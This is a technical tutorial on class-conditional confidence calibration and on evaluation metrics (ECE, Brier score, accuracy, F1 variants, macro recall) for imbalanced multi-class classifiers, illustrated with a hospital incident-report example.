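# Class-conditional confidence calibration for imbalanced multi-class classification

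## Class sizes, predicted probabilities and calibration: the basics

Class-conditional confidence calibration is how closely a classifier's predicted probabilities for each class match how often that class actually occurs. Checking each class separately matters mainly when the classes differ greatly in size. A classifier can then have high overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the largest class, while its probabilities for a rare class are far off and therefore unreliable for deciding which cases need a second look.

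### Probabilities, labels and class shares

Many classifiers output one probability per class, and the probabilities for a single case add up to 1. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort incident reports into routine matters (class A), equipment faults (class B) and medication errors (class C). For one report the output might be 0.70 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. The *hard label* is the single class that the classifier returns without its probability, normally the most probable class, which here is A. The *confidence* is the probability of that class, here 0.70. With three classes, the confidence is at least one third when the hard label is the most probable class, because three probabilities below one third can't add up to 1.

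Reducing the probabilities to a label discards information about how confident the model was. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses a toy set of nine animal pictures, in which a dog is classified as a toad with confidence 0.92 and a cat is classified as a dog with confidence 0.51. These count as two equal mistakes if only the labels are compared, but the probabilities show that the first prediction was very confident and the second was close to a coin flip.

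Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the order of the probabilities is a separate matter from their size. Calibration concerns the size, while the order bears on *discrimination*, which is how well the predictions separate cases of a class from other cases. If the hospital's classifier halved its probability for C on every report, the reports would keep the same order from most to least likely medication error, so checking the order alone would not detect the change.

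A *class share* is the fraction of cases that belong to a class, regardless of what the classifier predicts. Statisticians also call it the "prior" or "prevalence". Classes with large shares are *majority classes*, and those with small shares are *minority classes*.

### The confusion matrix, recall and precision

The hospital has 10,000 reports whose true type its staff have established. Of these, 9,000 belong to class A, 900 to B and 100 to C, so the class shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. A *confusion matrix* cross-tabulates the true classes with the hard labels:

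| True class | Label A | Label B | Label C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 8,910 | 80 | 10 | 9,000 |
| B (equipment fault) | 330 | 560 | 10 | 900 |
| C (medication error) | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 9,290 | 660 | 50 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, read along a row, is the fraction of a class's true cases that the classifier finds. Of the 100 reports that are medication errors, 30 carry the label C, so recall for C is 30%. The classifier labelled half of the medication errors routine. *Precision*, read down a column, is the fraction of predictions of a class that are right. The classifier labelled 50 reports C, and 30 of them are medication errors, so precision for C is 60%. For B, recall is 62% (560 of 900) and precision is 85% (560 of 660). For A, recall is 99% and precision is 96%.

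Some authors lay the table out the other way round. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, puts predictions in the rows and true outcomes in the columns. Applying the reading rule above to such a table swaps recall and precision. Meteorologists also call recall "hit rate" and precision "success ratio".

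Recall conditions on the true class, so for C it is the share of medication-error reports that the classifier labels C. Precision conditions on the predicted class, which makes it sensitive to class shares. Only 10 of the 9,000 routine reports (about 0.1%) are labeled C, but they make up a fifth of the C column. If the hospital had received 900 routine reports and the classifier had made mistakes at the same rate, one of them would have been labeled C. Precision for C would then have been 30 of 41, or about 73%, and recall would still have been 30%. Prati and Johari use the term "skew-invariant" for measures that, like recall, do not change when only the class shares change.

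It often helps to look at a class *one-vs-rest*, which means treating that class as "yes" and all the others together as "no". For C, the 10,000 reports then split into 30 hits, 70 misses, 20 false alarms and 9,880 correct negatives. The correct negatives include the 80 routine reports misclassified as B and the 330 equipment faults misclassified as A, because these reports are not medication errors and were not labelled as such.

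The confusion matrix doesn't record the predicted probabilities. Of the 50 reports labelled C (medication error), 30 are correct, whether the model's average confidence in those labels was 0.60 or 0.95. An average of 0.60 matches the observed accuracy. With an average of 0.95, staff would expect 47 or 48 of the reports to be medication errors, but only 30 are.

### Calibration of a yes/no forecast

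Meteorologists dealt with this problem long before machine learning took it up, and their yes/no case is still the easiest place to start. In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described a weather forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance of rain. The same has to hold at every other value he uses. In symbols, with *Y* = 1 when the event happens and *s* for the forecast probability:

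$$P(Y = 1 \mid s = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 200 separate days. Rain on about 60 of them agrees with the forecast, but rain on 100 does not. A single day can't show whether the probabilities are reliable. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day after an 80% forecast does not make the forecast wrong, because 80% does not mean rain is certain. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

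Calibration is conditional on the reported score. To assess it, one collects the days with a 30% forecast and checks how often it rained, rather than collecting the rainy days and checking their forecasts. The 60 rainy days in the example all had a forecast of only 30%, but that does not make the forecaster miscalibrated.

Calibration in this sense is also a weak requirement. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day satisfies it. In the hospital, a classifier that gave every report a probability of 0.01 for class C would be calibrated for the event "medication error", because 100 of the 10,000 reports are medication errors, but it would not help find them. There is more than one way to extend the definition to three classes, depending on which probabilities one collects.

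### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis against the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the probabilities were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives an example in which unusually warm conditions with a forecast probability of 65% occur closer to 55% of the time, so that point is below the diagonal.

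Classifiers rarely output exactly the same probability twice, so we first group cases into *bins* of similar probability. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. In the bin from 40 to 49%, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. In the bin from 20 to 29%, rain followed 7 of 31, or 23%, which is within the bin's range.

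Plotting each bin's point at the centre of the bin can make a well-calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. For example, a classifier that gives only the probabilities 0 and 1 and is always right is perfectly calibrated, but with two equal-width bins its points are plotted at predicted probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0 and 1. Plotting each point at the average predicted probability of the cases in its bin avoids this.

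*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between probability and observed frequency, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}(B_m) - \bar{s}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *M* the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| the number of cases in bin *m*. The term *s̄* is the average forecast probability in the bin and *ȳ* the observed frequency of the event. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 30 cases, 10 of which are "yes", and five bins of equal width:

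| Probability | Cases | Average probability | Observed frequency | Gap | Cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| above 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| above 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| above 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 3.36 |
| above 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 5.62, and dividing by 30 gives an ECE of about 0.187. Three fifths of the ECE comes from the fourth bin, where seven cases had an average probability of 0.77 but only two were "yes".

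The formula takes absolute values, so the single number doesn't show the direction of the error. The table shows that the probabilities are too high in the third and fourth bins and too low in the other three. The result also depends on the number of bins. The top bin's observed frequency of 100% is weak evidence because it comes from only two cases.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better:

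$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A 0.7 forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The formula above is the yes/no version, which runs from 0 to 1. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sums the squared differences over all the classes, so its version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice as large for a yes/no event. If the hospital's classifier gives a report probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the true class is the second, equipment fault, the score on Brier's version is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14. Both versions are in use, so anyone comparing two published scores has to check which version each one uses.

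Brier's example has ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Giving a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some ability to tell wet occasions from dry ones.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse, as with the Brier score.

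If the true chance of rain is 0.3 and the forecaster reports *s*, the expected squared error is 0.3(1 − *s*)² + 0.7*s*², which equals 0.21 + (*s* − 0.3)² and is lowest at *s* = 0.3. The expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − *s*) + 0.7*s* = 0.3 + 0.4*s*, which is lowest at *s* = 0, so a forecaster would score best by ruling out rain on a day with a 30% chance of it. Brier had this sort of gaming in mind when he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

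A constant forecast equal to the class share has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though it does not distinguish one example from another. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ECE together with a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score is proper, but it is not very sensitive to rare classes. WMO warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it becomes to get a good score without any real skill. For example, when class C is treated as a yes/no event over all 10,000 reports, a classifier that gives every report a probability of 0 for C has a Brier score of 0.0100, even though it rules out all 100 medication errors with complete certainty. A classifier that gives every report the correct class share of 0.01 scores 0.0099.

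## What accuracy and F1 measure, and what they leave out

Accuracy and F1 are computed from the confusion matrix, so they depend on a classifier's predicted labels and not on the probabilities behind them. They differ in how much weight they give a rare class, so they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

### Accuracy as a weighted mean of recalls

*Accuracy* is the fraction of cases that get the right label. The hospital's classifier labels 8,910 + 560 + 30 = 9,500 of its 10,000 reports correctly, so its accuracy is 95.0%. To see what each class contributes, let *N*ₖ be the number of cases that truly belong to class *k* and *c*ₖ the number of those with the right label:

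$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac{c_k}{N_k} = \sum_k \pi_k R_k$$

Here πₖ is the share of class *k* and *R*ₖ is its recall, so accuracy is the mean of the recalls weighted by class share. In the hospital, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.622 + 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.891 + 0.056 + 0.003.

Correctly labeled medication errors account for 0.3 percentage points of the classifier's 95.0% accuracy, and would account for only 1.0 point if it found every one. A classifier that labeled every report A would have an accuracy of 90%. If the hospital's classifier labeled as A the 50 reports it now labels C, it would lose 30 correct labels and gain 10, and its accuracy would fall from 95.0% to 94.8%.

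### F1 for a single class

The *F1 score* of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision *P*ₖ and recall *R*ₖ. With *L*ₖ for the number of cases that the classifier labels *k*, it simplifies to a ratio of counts:

$$F1_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k} = \frac{2c_k}{L_k+N_k}$$

For C this is 2 × 30 / (50 + 100) = 0.400.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
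| B (equipment fault) | 0.848 | 0.622 | 0.718 |
| C (medication error) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

The F1 formula does not use the 9,880 correct negatives for C. If the hospital added thousands of routine reports that the classifier labelled correctly, accuracy would rise but the F1 for C would stay at 0.400. F1 therefore treats "yes" and "no" asymmetrically, which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, regard as a problem whenever both kinds of mistake are serious. The same labels give an F1 of 0.400 for "medication error" and 0.995 for "not a medication error".

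An F1 of 0.400 is also hard to interpret. Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, cites a result by Hand and Christen that F1 is a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall, with weights that depend on the classifier. For C, precision has a weight of 50/150 and recall a weight of 100/150, because the classifier uses the label C 50 times and there are 100 medication errors. If it used the label 200 times, precision would have two thirds of the weight.

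The *Jaccard index*, F1/(2 − F1), is easier to interpret than F1. For C, 120 reports are medication errors, labeled C, or both, and 30 are both, so the index is 30/120 = 0.25.

### Micro, weighted and macro averages

A problem with several classes has several F1 scores, and there are at least three common ways to combine them. *Micro F1* adds up the hits, false alarms and misses of all the classes and then applies the formula once. When each case has one true class and gets one label, micro F1 is the same number as accuracy. Every wrong label is a false alarm for the class that the classifier chose and a miss for the class that it should have chosen, so the total of false alarms and the total of misses both equal the number of errors, *E*. With *T* correct labels,

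$$\text{micro F1} = \frac{2T}{2T + E + E} = \frac{T}{T+E} = \text{accuracy.}$$

The hospital's classifier has 380 + 100 + 20 = 500 false alarms and 90 + 340 + 70 = 500 misses, so micro F1 is 19,000/20,000 = 0.950. Researchers still report micro F1 under its own name. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), for example, uses it for three-class problems and notes that it equals accuracy there. Micro F1 and accuracy can differ when a case can have several labels, like an article with several subject tags.

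*Weighted F1* is the mean of the per-class F1 scores weighted by class share, here 0.945. *Macro F1* is their unweighted mean, (0.974 + 0.718 + 0.400)/3 = 0.697. *Macro recall*, also called balanced accuracy, is the unweighted mean of the per-class recalls, 0.637.

If the classifier stopped predicting label C, weighted F1 would fall only from 0.945 to 0.940, a drop about as small as the one in accuracy. Macro F1 would fall from 0.697 to 0.564, because macro averaging gives the class of 100 medication errors the same weight as the class of 9,000 routine reports.

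### Two formulas with one name

Some authors instead compute "macro F1" as the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall over the classes. In the hospital example, mean precision is 0.803 and mean recall is 0.637, which gives 0.710 rather than 0.697.

Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the F1 of average precision and average recall is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores, and that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class. Averaging precision and recall first lets high precision in one class make up for low recall in another.

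The gap between the average of the per-class F1s and the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall is largest when some classes have precision near 1 and recall near 0, and the rest have the reverse. Every class then has an F1 near 0, so the average is also near 0. But if *r* of the *n* classes have high precision and the other *s* have high recall, mean precision is about *r*/*n*, mean recall is about *s*/*n*, and their harmonic mean is about 2*rs*/*n*². That is about 0.5 when the classes split evenly and 4/9 when three classes split two to one.

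In one two-class example, a classifier assigns 10,100 of 10,200 cases to one class, although only 100 of them belong there, and labels the other 100 cases correctly. Its macro F1 is 0.505 when computed as the harmonic mean of macro-averaged precision and recall, but 0.020 when computed as the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, shifting labels towards one class raises the F1 of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average of the F1s from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the average of the F1s because people usually choose macro F1 to give rare and common classes equal weight. From here on, "macro F1" means the average of the per-class F1 scores.

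### Five properties of a score

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, asked what researchers want when they choose a "macro" score, and turned the answers into five properties that a score either has or lacks:

- *Monotonicity*: a correct label never lowers the score, and a wrong one never raises it.
- *Class sensitivity*: the score depends on which classes the right and wrong labels fall in, as well as on how many there are.
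- *Class decomposability*: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class.
- *Prevalence invariance*: the score stays the same if a class grows or shrinks while the proportions of its cases that get each label do not change.
- *Chance correction*: a classifier that guesses without looking at the case can't score above a known ceiling, which depends at most on the number of classes.

He also examined two scores that subtract the agreement expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), where chance is the expected accuracy of random guessing that uses each label as often as the classifier does. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) has the same numerator and a different denominator.

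| Score | Hospital value | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance ceiling, *n* classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | 0.950 | yes | no | no | no | none |
| Macro recall | 0.637 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1/*n* |
| Macro precision | 0.803 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/*n* |
| Macro F1 | 0.697 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1/*n* |
| F1 of the averages | 0.710 | yes | yes | no | no | 1/*n* |
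| Weighted F1 | 0.945 | no | yes | no | no | none |
| Kappa | 0.683 | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| MCC | 0.695 | no | yes | no | no | 0 |

Macro recall is the only score in the table with all five properties. Weighted F1 has just one, and Opitz could find no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. MCC and kappa violate monotonicity because extra errors can raise them, but the increase can be small. In Opitz's example, MCC rises from 0 to 0.07 and kappa from 0 to 0.02.

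If the hospital had 900 routine reports instead of 9,000 and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would be 77.9% instead of 95.0%. Macro F1 would fall from 0.697 to 0.666 because it includes precision. Macro recall would stay at 0.637.

Opitz's test doesn't determine which properties a given user needs, and he remains agnostic on that question. Kappa and MCC can still reveal a problem that accuracy hides. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared scores on ten classification datasets. On two with highly unequal class sizes, accuracy stayed relatively high, while MCC reflected the models' poor performance on the minority class.

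### One contest, several possible winners

In 2017, 38 teams entered a SemEval contest to sort English tweets into negative, neutral and positive. Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, ranked the systems by macro recall because it is more robust than accuracy to unequal class sizes. Answering "neutral" every time would have given an accuracy of 48.3% but a macro recall of only 33.3%. One system came tenth by macro recall and thirtieth by accuracy.

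Opitz recomputed the ranking of the best eight systems under other scores. The table shows three of them, with his letters for the systems and all values in percent.

| System | Official rank | Recall, negative | Recall, neutral | Recall, positive | Macro recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | joint 1st | 82.9 | 51.2 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 65.1 |
| B | joint 1st | 87.8 | 51.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 65.8 |
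| E | 5th | 69.8 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 66.4 |

The test set had 3,972 negative, 5,937 neutral and 2,375 positive tweets, or 32.3%, 48.3% and 19.3%. Weighting the recalls by these shares gives an accuracy of 65.8% for B and 66.4% for E, the highest in the contest.

B leads E by 18.0 points on negative tweets and trails by 12.6 on neutral ones. The lead outweighs the deficit when each class counts for a third, but not quite when neutral tweets make up nearly half of the total. Both scores are correct, and they rank B and E differently because they weight the classes differently.

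Opitz argues that E may be the better choice if nobody knows what mix of tweets to expect. Accuracy is a weighted mean of the class recalls, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. If the recalls stay the same on new data, E's accuracy will be between 64.0% and 69.8% whatever the mix, while B's could be from 51.4% to 87.8%.

The official ranking may have affected how often the papers were cited. When Opitz looked up the citations, the paper on A had 555, the paper on B 271 and the paper on E 23. He considers citation counts a very coarse measure and any link to the ranking speculative.

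These organisers had at least given reasons for their score. Opitz also read 42 overview papers for SemEval classification tasks from the preceding five years. Ten gave a formula for the score they used. Thirty-one gave no argument for it or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard", and six gave a weak argument. Opitz reports that 10.9% gave a sensible argument, but that is not a whole number of papers out of 42.

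Leaving out the formula for macro F1 has caused trouble. One team in a 2023 contest reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers computed macro F1 from averaged precision and recall.

In medical imaging, too, scores are sometimes chosen out of habit. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) asked the organisers of 138 competitions to justify their choice of scores, and in 24% of the competitions the choice was based on common practice.

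### When accuracy or macro recall is the right score

Accuracy is useful in practice when all mistakes are about equally serious and the class shares in use will match those in the test data. It is then the chance that the next predicted label is right.

Class shares can differ between training and test data without warning. In the 2017 tweet contest, 16% of the organisers' training tweets were negative, against 32% of their test tweets. *Amobee at SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2017) describes an entry whose training data was resampled on the assumption that the test data would have a similar mix, and in hindsight calls the assumption "misguided".

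Macro recall avoids this dependence. If one of the three classes is chosen at random, and then a report from that class, the chance that the report has the right label is 0.637. Opitz points out that per-class recalls also allow an estimate of precision on new, unlabelled data, which is a class's recall times its expected share, divided by the fraction of cases that the classifier gives that label. For C in the hospital this is 0.30 × 0.01 / 0.005 = 0.60. Old precisions do not yield new recalls in the same way. The precision estimate depends on the classifier's error rates within each class staying the same, and a change in the kind of report could alter them.

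*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that the error rate (1 − accuracy) and the balanced error rate (1 − macro recall) are both special cases of *expected cost*, which averages the costs assigned to each combination of true class and decision. The error rate assigns a cost of 1 to every mistake, while the balanced error rate assigns 1/(*n*π*ₖ*) to a mistake on a case of class *k*, where *n* is the number of classes and π*ₖ* is the proportion of cases in class *k*. In the hospital example, that is 0.37 for a routine report and 33.3 for a medication error.

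Ranking classifiers by macro recall thus amounts to treating a mislabelled medication error as 90 times as bad as a mislabelled routine report. This figure is only the ratio of the class shares, and the hospital may weigh the two mistakes quite differently. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends choosing the costs to suit the task, and advises against F-scores and MCC. The costs also determine how probable a medication error must be before a report is worth flagging.

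Macro recall also has a limitation, because it ignores precision. If a second classifier labels all 100 medication errors C, but also 900 more routine reports, macro recall rises from 0.637 to 0.837. Precision for C falls from 60% to about 10%, so staff would open about ten flagged reports for each medication error they found. Reinke and colleagues list this as a pitfall, noting that when classes are very unequal in size, accuracy and balanced accuracy can both be high despite many false positives. Whether the second classifier is worse depends on how serious a missed medication error is for the hospital.

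None of the common scores account for how serious a confusion is. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) gives the example of self-rated health, where predicting "very good" for someone who answered "very poor" counts the same as predicting "poor".

### Choosing labels to maximise F1

Changing the probability threshold above which a classifier predicts a positive can often raise its F1 without retraining. Lipton and colleagues derived the threshold that maximizes F1. Their results apply to yes/no decisions made separately for each label.

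Suppose that the probabilities are calibrated and that the classifier currently says "yes" to *L* cases, of which *c* are right, while *N*₁ cases are truly "yes". Its F1 is *F* = 2*c*/(*L* + *N*₁). Now let it also say "yes" to a small group of *m* further cases, each with probability *s*. On average *ms* of them are right, so the new score is

$$F' = \frac{2c + 2ms}{L + N_1 + m}.$$

The numerator has grown by 2*ms* and the denominator by *m*. The fraction rises when the ratio of these additions, 2*s*, exceeds its current value *F*, so the extra cases improve F1 exactly when *s* > *F*/2. At the best achievable score, *F*\*, no change can improve F1, so every case above *F*\*/2 must already be a "yes" and every case below it a "no". The best threshold is therefore half of the best F1.

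Lipton and colleagues prove a more general version for scores that aren't probabilities. The best classifier assigns a case to the class if the odds that the case belongs to it, given the score, are at least the classifier's Jaccard index.

With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. If the hospital's best achievable F1 for medication errors were 0.40, the threshold would be 0.20, and the classifier would flag even reports that were four times as likely to be something else.

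The threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with probability 0.1 gets a "yes" if it is the most probable case in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has probability 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3, so the same case gets a "no". Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, make the same objection to macro F1 in medicine, that the reward for a decision about one patient depends on the other patients.

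An uninformative classifier is the extreme case. Suppose it gives every case the class share π as its probability, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If it says "yes" to *L* of *N* cases, about π*L* are right, and the expected F1 is

$$\frac{2\pi L}{L + \pi N} = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi N/L}.$$

This grows with *L*, so the best policy is to predict "yes" for every case. For medication errors, with π = 0.01, that means flagging all 10,000 reports, which gives an F1 of 0.0198. The threshold rule leads to the same policy, since half of 0.0198 is 0.0099, just under π.

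A low F1 score that would be unacceptable on a single yes/no problem is easy to miss in a macro average over many labels. Lipton and colleagues encountered this when assigning subject terms to biomedical articles from their titles and abstracts. There were 26,853 possible terms, and an article could have several. They trained linear regression models on word counts and then chose each term's threshold to maximise macro F1.

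The threshold for "Humans" was 0.458, half of that term's best F1 of 0.916. For "Platypus", the best F1 was 0.00047 and the threshold 0.00023, and the system assigned the term to 980 articles. It assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles, possibly because compressing the word counts had removed the rare words that identified those terms. When Lipton and colleagues chose thresholds for micro F1, they saw nothing odd, because micro F1 penalizes a false alarm on a rare term as much as one on a common term.

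The same paper qualifies the idea that macro F1 gives every class equal weight. If a classifier has no useful information about two labels with class shares of 0.5 and 0.1, predicting both labels for every example gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, and a macro F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the common label would raise macro F1 to 0.59, while perfect predictions on the rare one would raise it to about 0.83. Macro F1 favours rare labels in the sense that there is more to gain from predicting them well.

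Thresholds chosen on limited data also suffer from what Lipton and colleagues call a "winner's curse". With an uninformative classifier, the top-ranked case is a true "yes" with probability π. If it is, saying "yes" to that case alone gives a higher F1 than saying "yes" to every case, provided the sample has fewer than roughly 1/π² cases. For a class with a 1% share, that is about 10,000 cases, the size of the hospital's whole dataset. The F1 on the sample then greatly overstates the F1 on new cases.

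### The probabilities behind the labels

Calibrated probabilities make the best threshold easy to find, but a good F1 does not require them. Sumpter notes that the threshold that maximises F1 depends only on the ranking of the scores. If the classifier halved every probability for C, the staff could halve the threshold too and flag the same reports.

The probabilities can also change without changing the labels when there is no threshold to tune. For the report with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, squaring each one and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The order is the same, so the label is too. Doing this to every report would change nearly every probability but leave the confusion matrix as it was. Every score in the table of properties would therefore be identical.

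Two models therefore have the same accuracy (95.0%), macro F1 (0.697) and F1 for C (0.400) if they differ only in the probability they give the 50 reports labelled C, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.95 for the second. But the yes/no version of the Brier score over these 50 reports is 0.24 for the first model and 0.36 for the second.

Averaged over all 10,000 reports, though, the difference is only 0.0006, since the Brier score is not very sensitive to rare classes.

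How much this matters depends on how people use the output. Flores and colleagues studied a case where the probabilities directly affect decisions. A doctor tests for one condition after another, in an order that depends on how probable each is and what its test costs. They simulated the cost of diagnosis with each of nearly 600 image classifiers, ranked the classifiers by that cost, and checked how closely different scores reproduced the ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

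On images of skin lesions, accuracy was 0.77, macro F1 was 0.74, and *log loss* was 0.84. Log loss is a proper scoring rule equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. On retinal scans, all three were between 0.87 and 0.88.

Flores and colleagues then randomly altered the models' confidence in a way similar to squaring and rescaling it. On skin lesions, agreement with the costs dropped to 0.62 for both accuracy and macro F1, and to 0.65 for log loss. On retinal scans, accuracy (0.85) and macro F1 (0.86) matched the costs better than log loss did (0.71). Scores based on hard labels can therefore help identify the model with lower costs, even in a task that relies on probabilities, but they cannot show whether a predicted probability of 0.95 for a medication error is trustworthy.

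## Confidence calibration, top-label calibration and class-wise calibration

Whether a prediction such as "medication error, 95%" is trustworthy depends on which past predictions one compares it with. Researchers use at least four definitions of calibration for multi-class problems, and a classifier can satisfy one of them exactly while its probabilities for a rare class are far off.

### Four definitions

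Let *Y* be the true class of a case, *S*ₖ the probability the classifier gives class *k*, and *Ŷ* the hard label, so that *S*_Ŷ is the confidence. Suppose someone at the hospital reads "class C, 60%" in a report.

*Confidence calibration* pools the predictions of all classes:

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid S_{\hat{Y}} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

The reader can conclude that 60% of all labels predicted with 60% confidence are right. This gives no information about class C in particular, because most of those labels may have been A or B.

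*Top-label calibration* keeps the predicted classes apart:

$$P(Y = k \mid \hat{Y} = k,\ S_k = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q.$$

Now the reader may conclude that 60% of the reports labelled C with a confidence of 60% are medication errors.

*Class-wise calibration* ignores the hard label and conditions on the probability of one class:

$$P(Y = k \mid S_k = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q.$$

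Under class-wise calibration, the reader may conclude that 60% of the reports with a probability of 0.60 for C are medication errors. Top-label calibration supports the same conclusion at 0.60, because a class with more than half of the probability is always the most probable one. At 0.5 and below the two definitions can differ, since C might have a probability of 0.40 while another class has a higher one.

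Unlike top-label calibration, class-wise calibration also constrains the probability of class C when it is as low as 0.02. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, illustrate why this matters with a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The 10% matters to the patient even though aggressive cancer is not the predicted class.

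*Canonical calibration*, also called multiclass calibration, conditions on all the probabilities at once:

$$P(Y = k \mid S_1 = s_1, \dots, S_K = s_K) = s_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every output } (s_1, \dots, s_K).$$

If the full output for the report was 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the reader may conclude that among all reports with exactly these three probabilities, 30% are routine, 10% are equipment faults and 60% are medication errors.

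The names vary in the literature. Kull, Perello-Nieto and colleagues (2019) coined "confidence calibration" in *Beyond temperature scaling*, and Gupta and Ramdas (2022) introduced top-label calibration in the sense above in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. But the "top-label calibration error" of Kumar and colleagues pools all the predicted classes, so it measures confidence calibration. The definition of "top-label calibration" in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) also pools them.

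"Marginal calibration" is ambiguous too. Kumar and colleagues use it for class-wise calibration, while *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) uses it for a weaker property, that the average predicted probability of each class equals the class's frequency. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking what each formula conditions on.

### Two patients with the same confidence

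Gupta and Ramdas argue for top-label calibration with an example of two equally common kinds of patient. A classifier predicts a different disease for each kind, always with a confidence of 0.6.

| Patient | Predicted disease | Confidence | How often the prediction is right | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | disease 1 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| b | disease 2 | 60% | 100% | 50% |

Across all patients, the prediction is right with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, so the classifier is perfectly confidence calibrated. But its 60% confidence is wrong for every patient, because disease 1 is present in only 20% of the patients predicted to have it, while disease 2 is present in all of the patients predicted to have it.

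The expected calibration error (ECE) comes in one version for each definition. Without bins, the confidence error and the top-label error are

$$\text{confidence error} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid S_{\hat{Y}}) - S_{\hat{Y}}\bigr|, \qquad \text{top-label error} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid \hat{Y}, S_{\hat{Y}}) - S_{\hat{Y}}\bigr|.$$

For the two patients, the confidence error is 0 and the top-label error is 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4.

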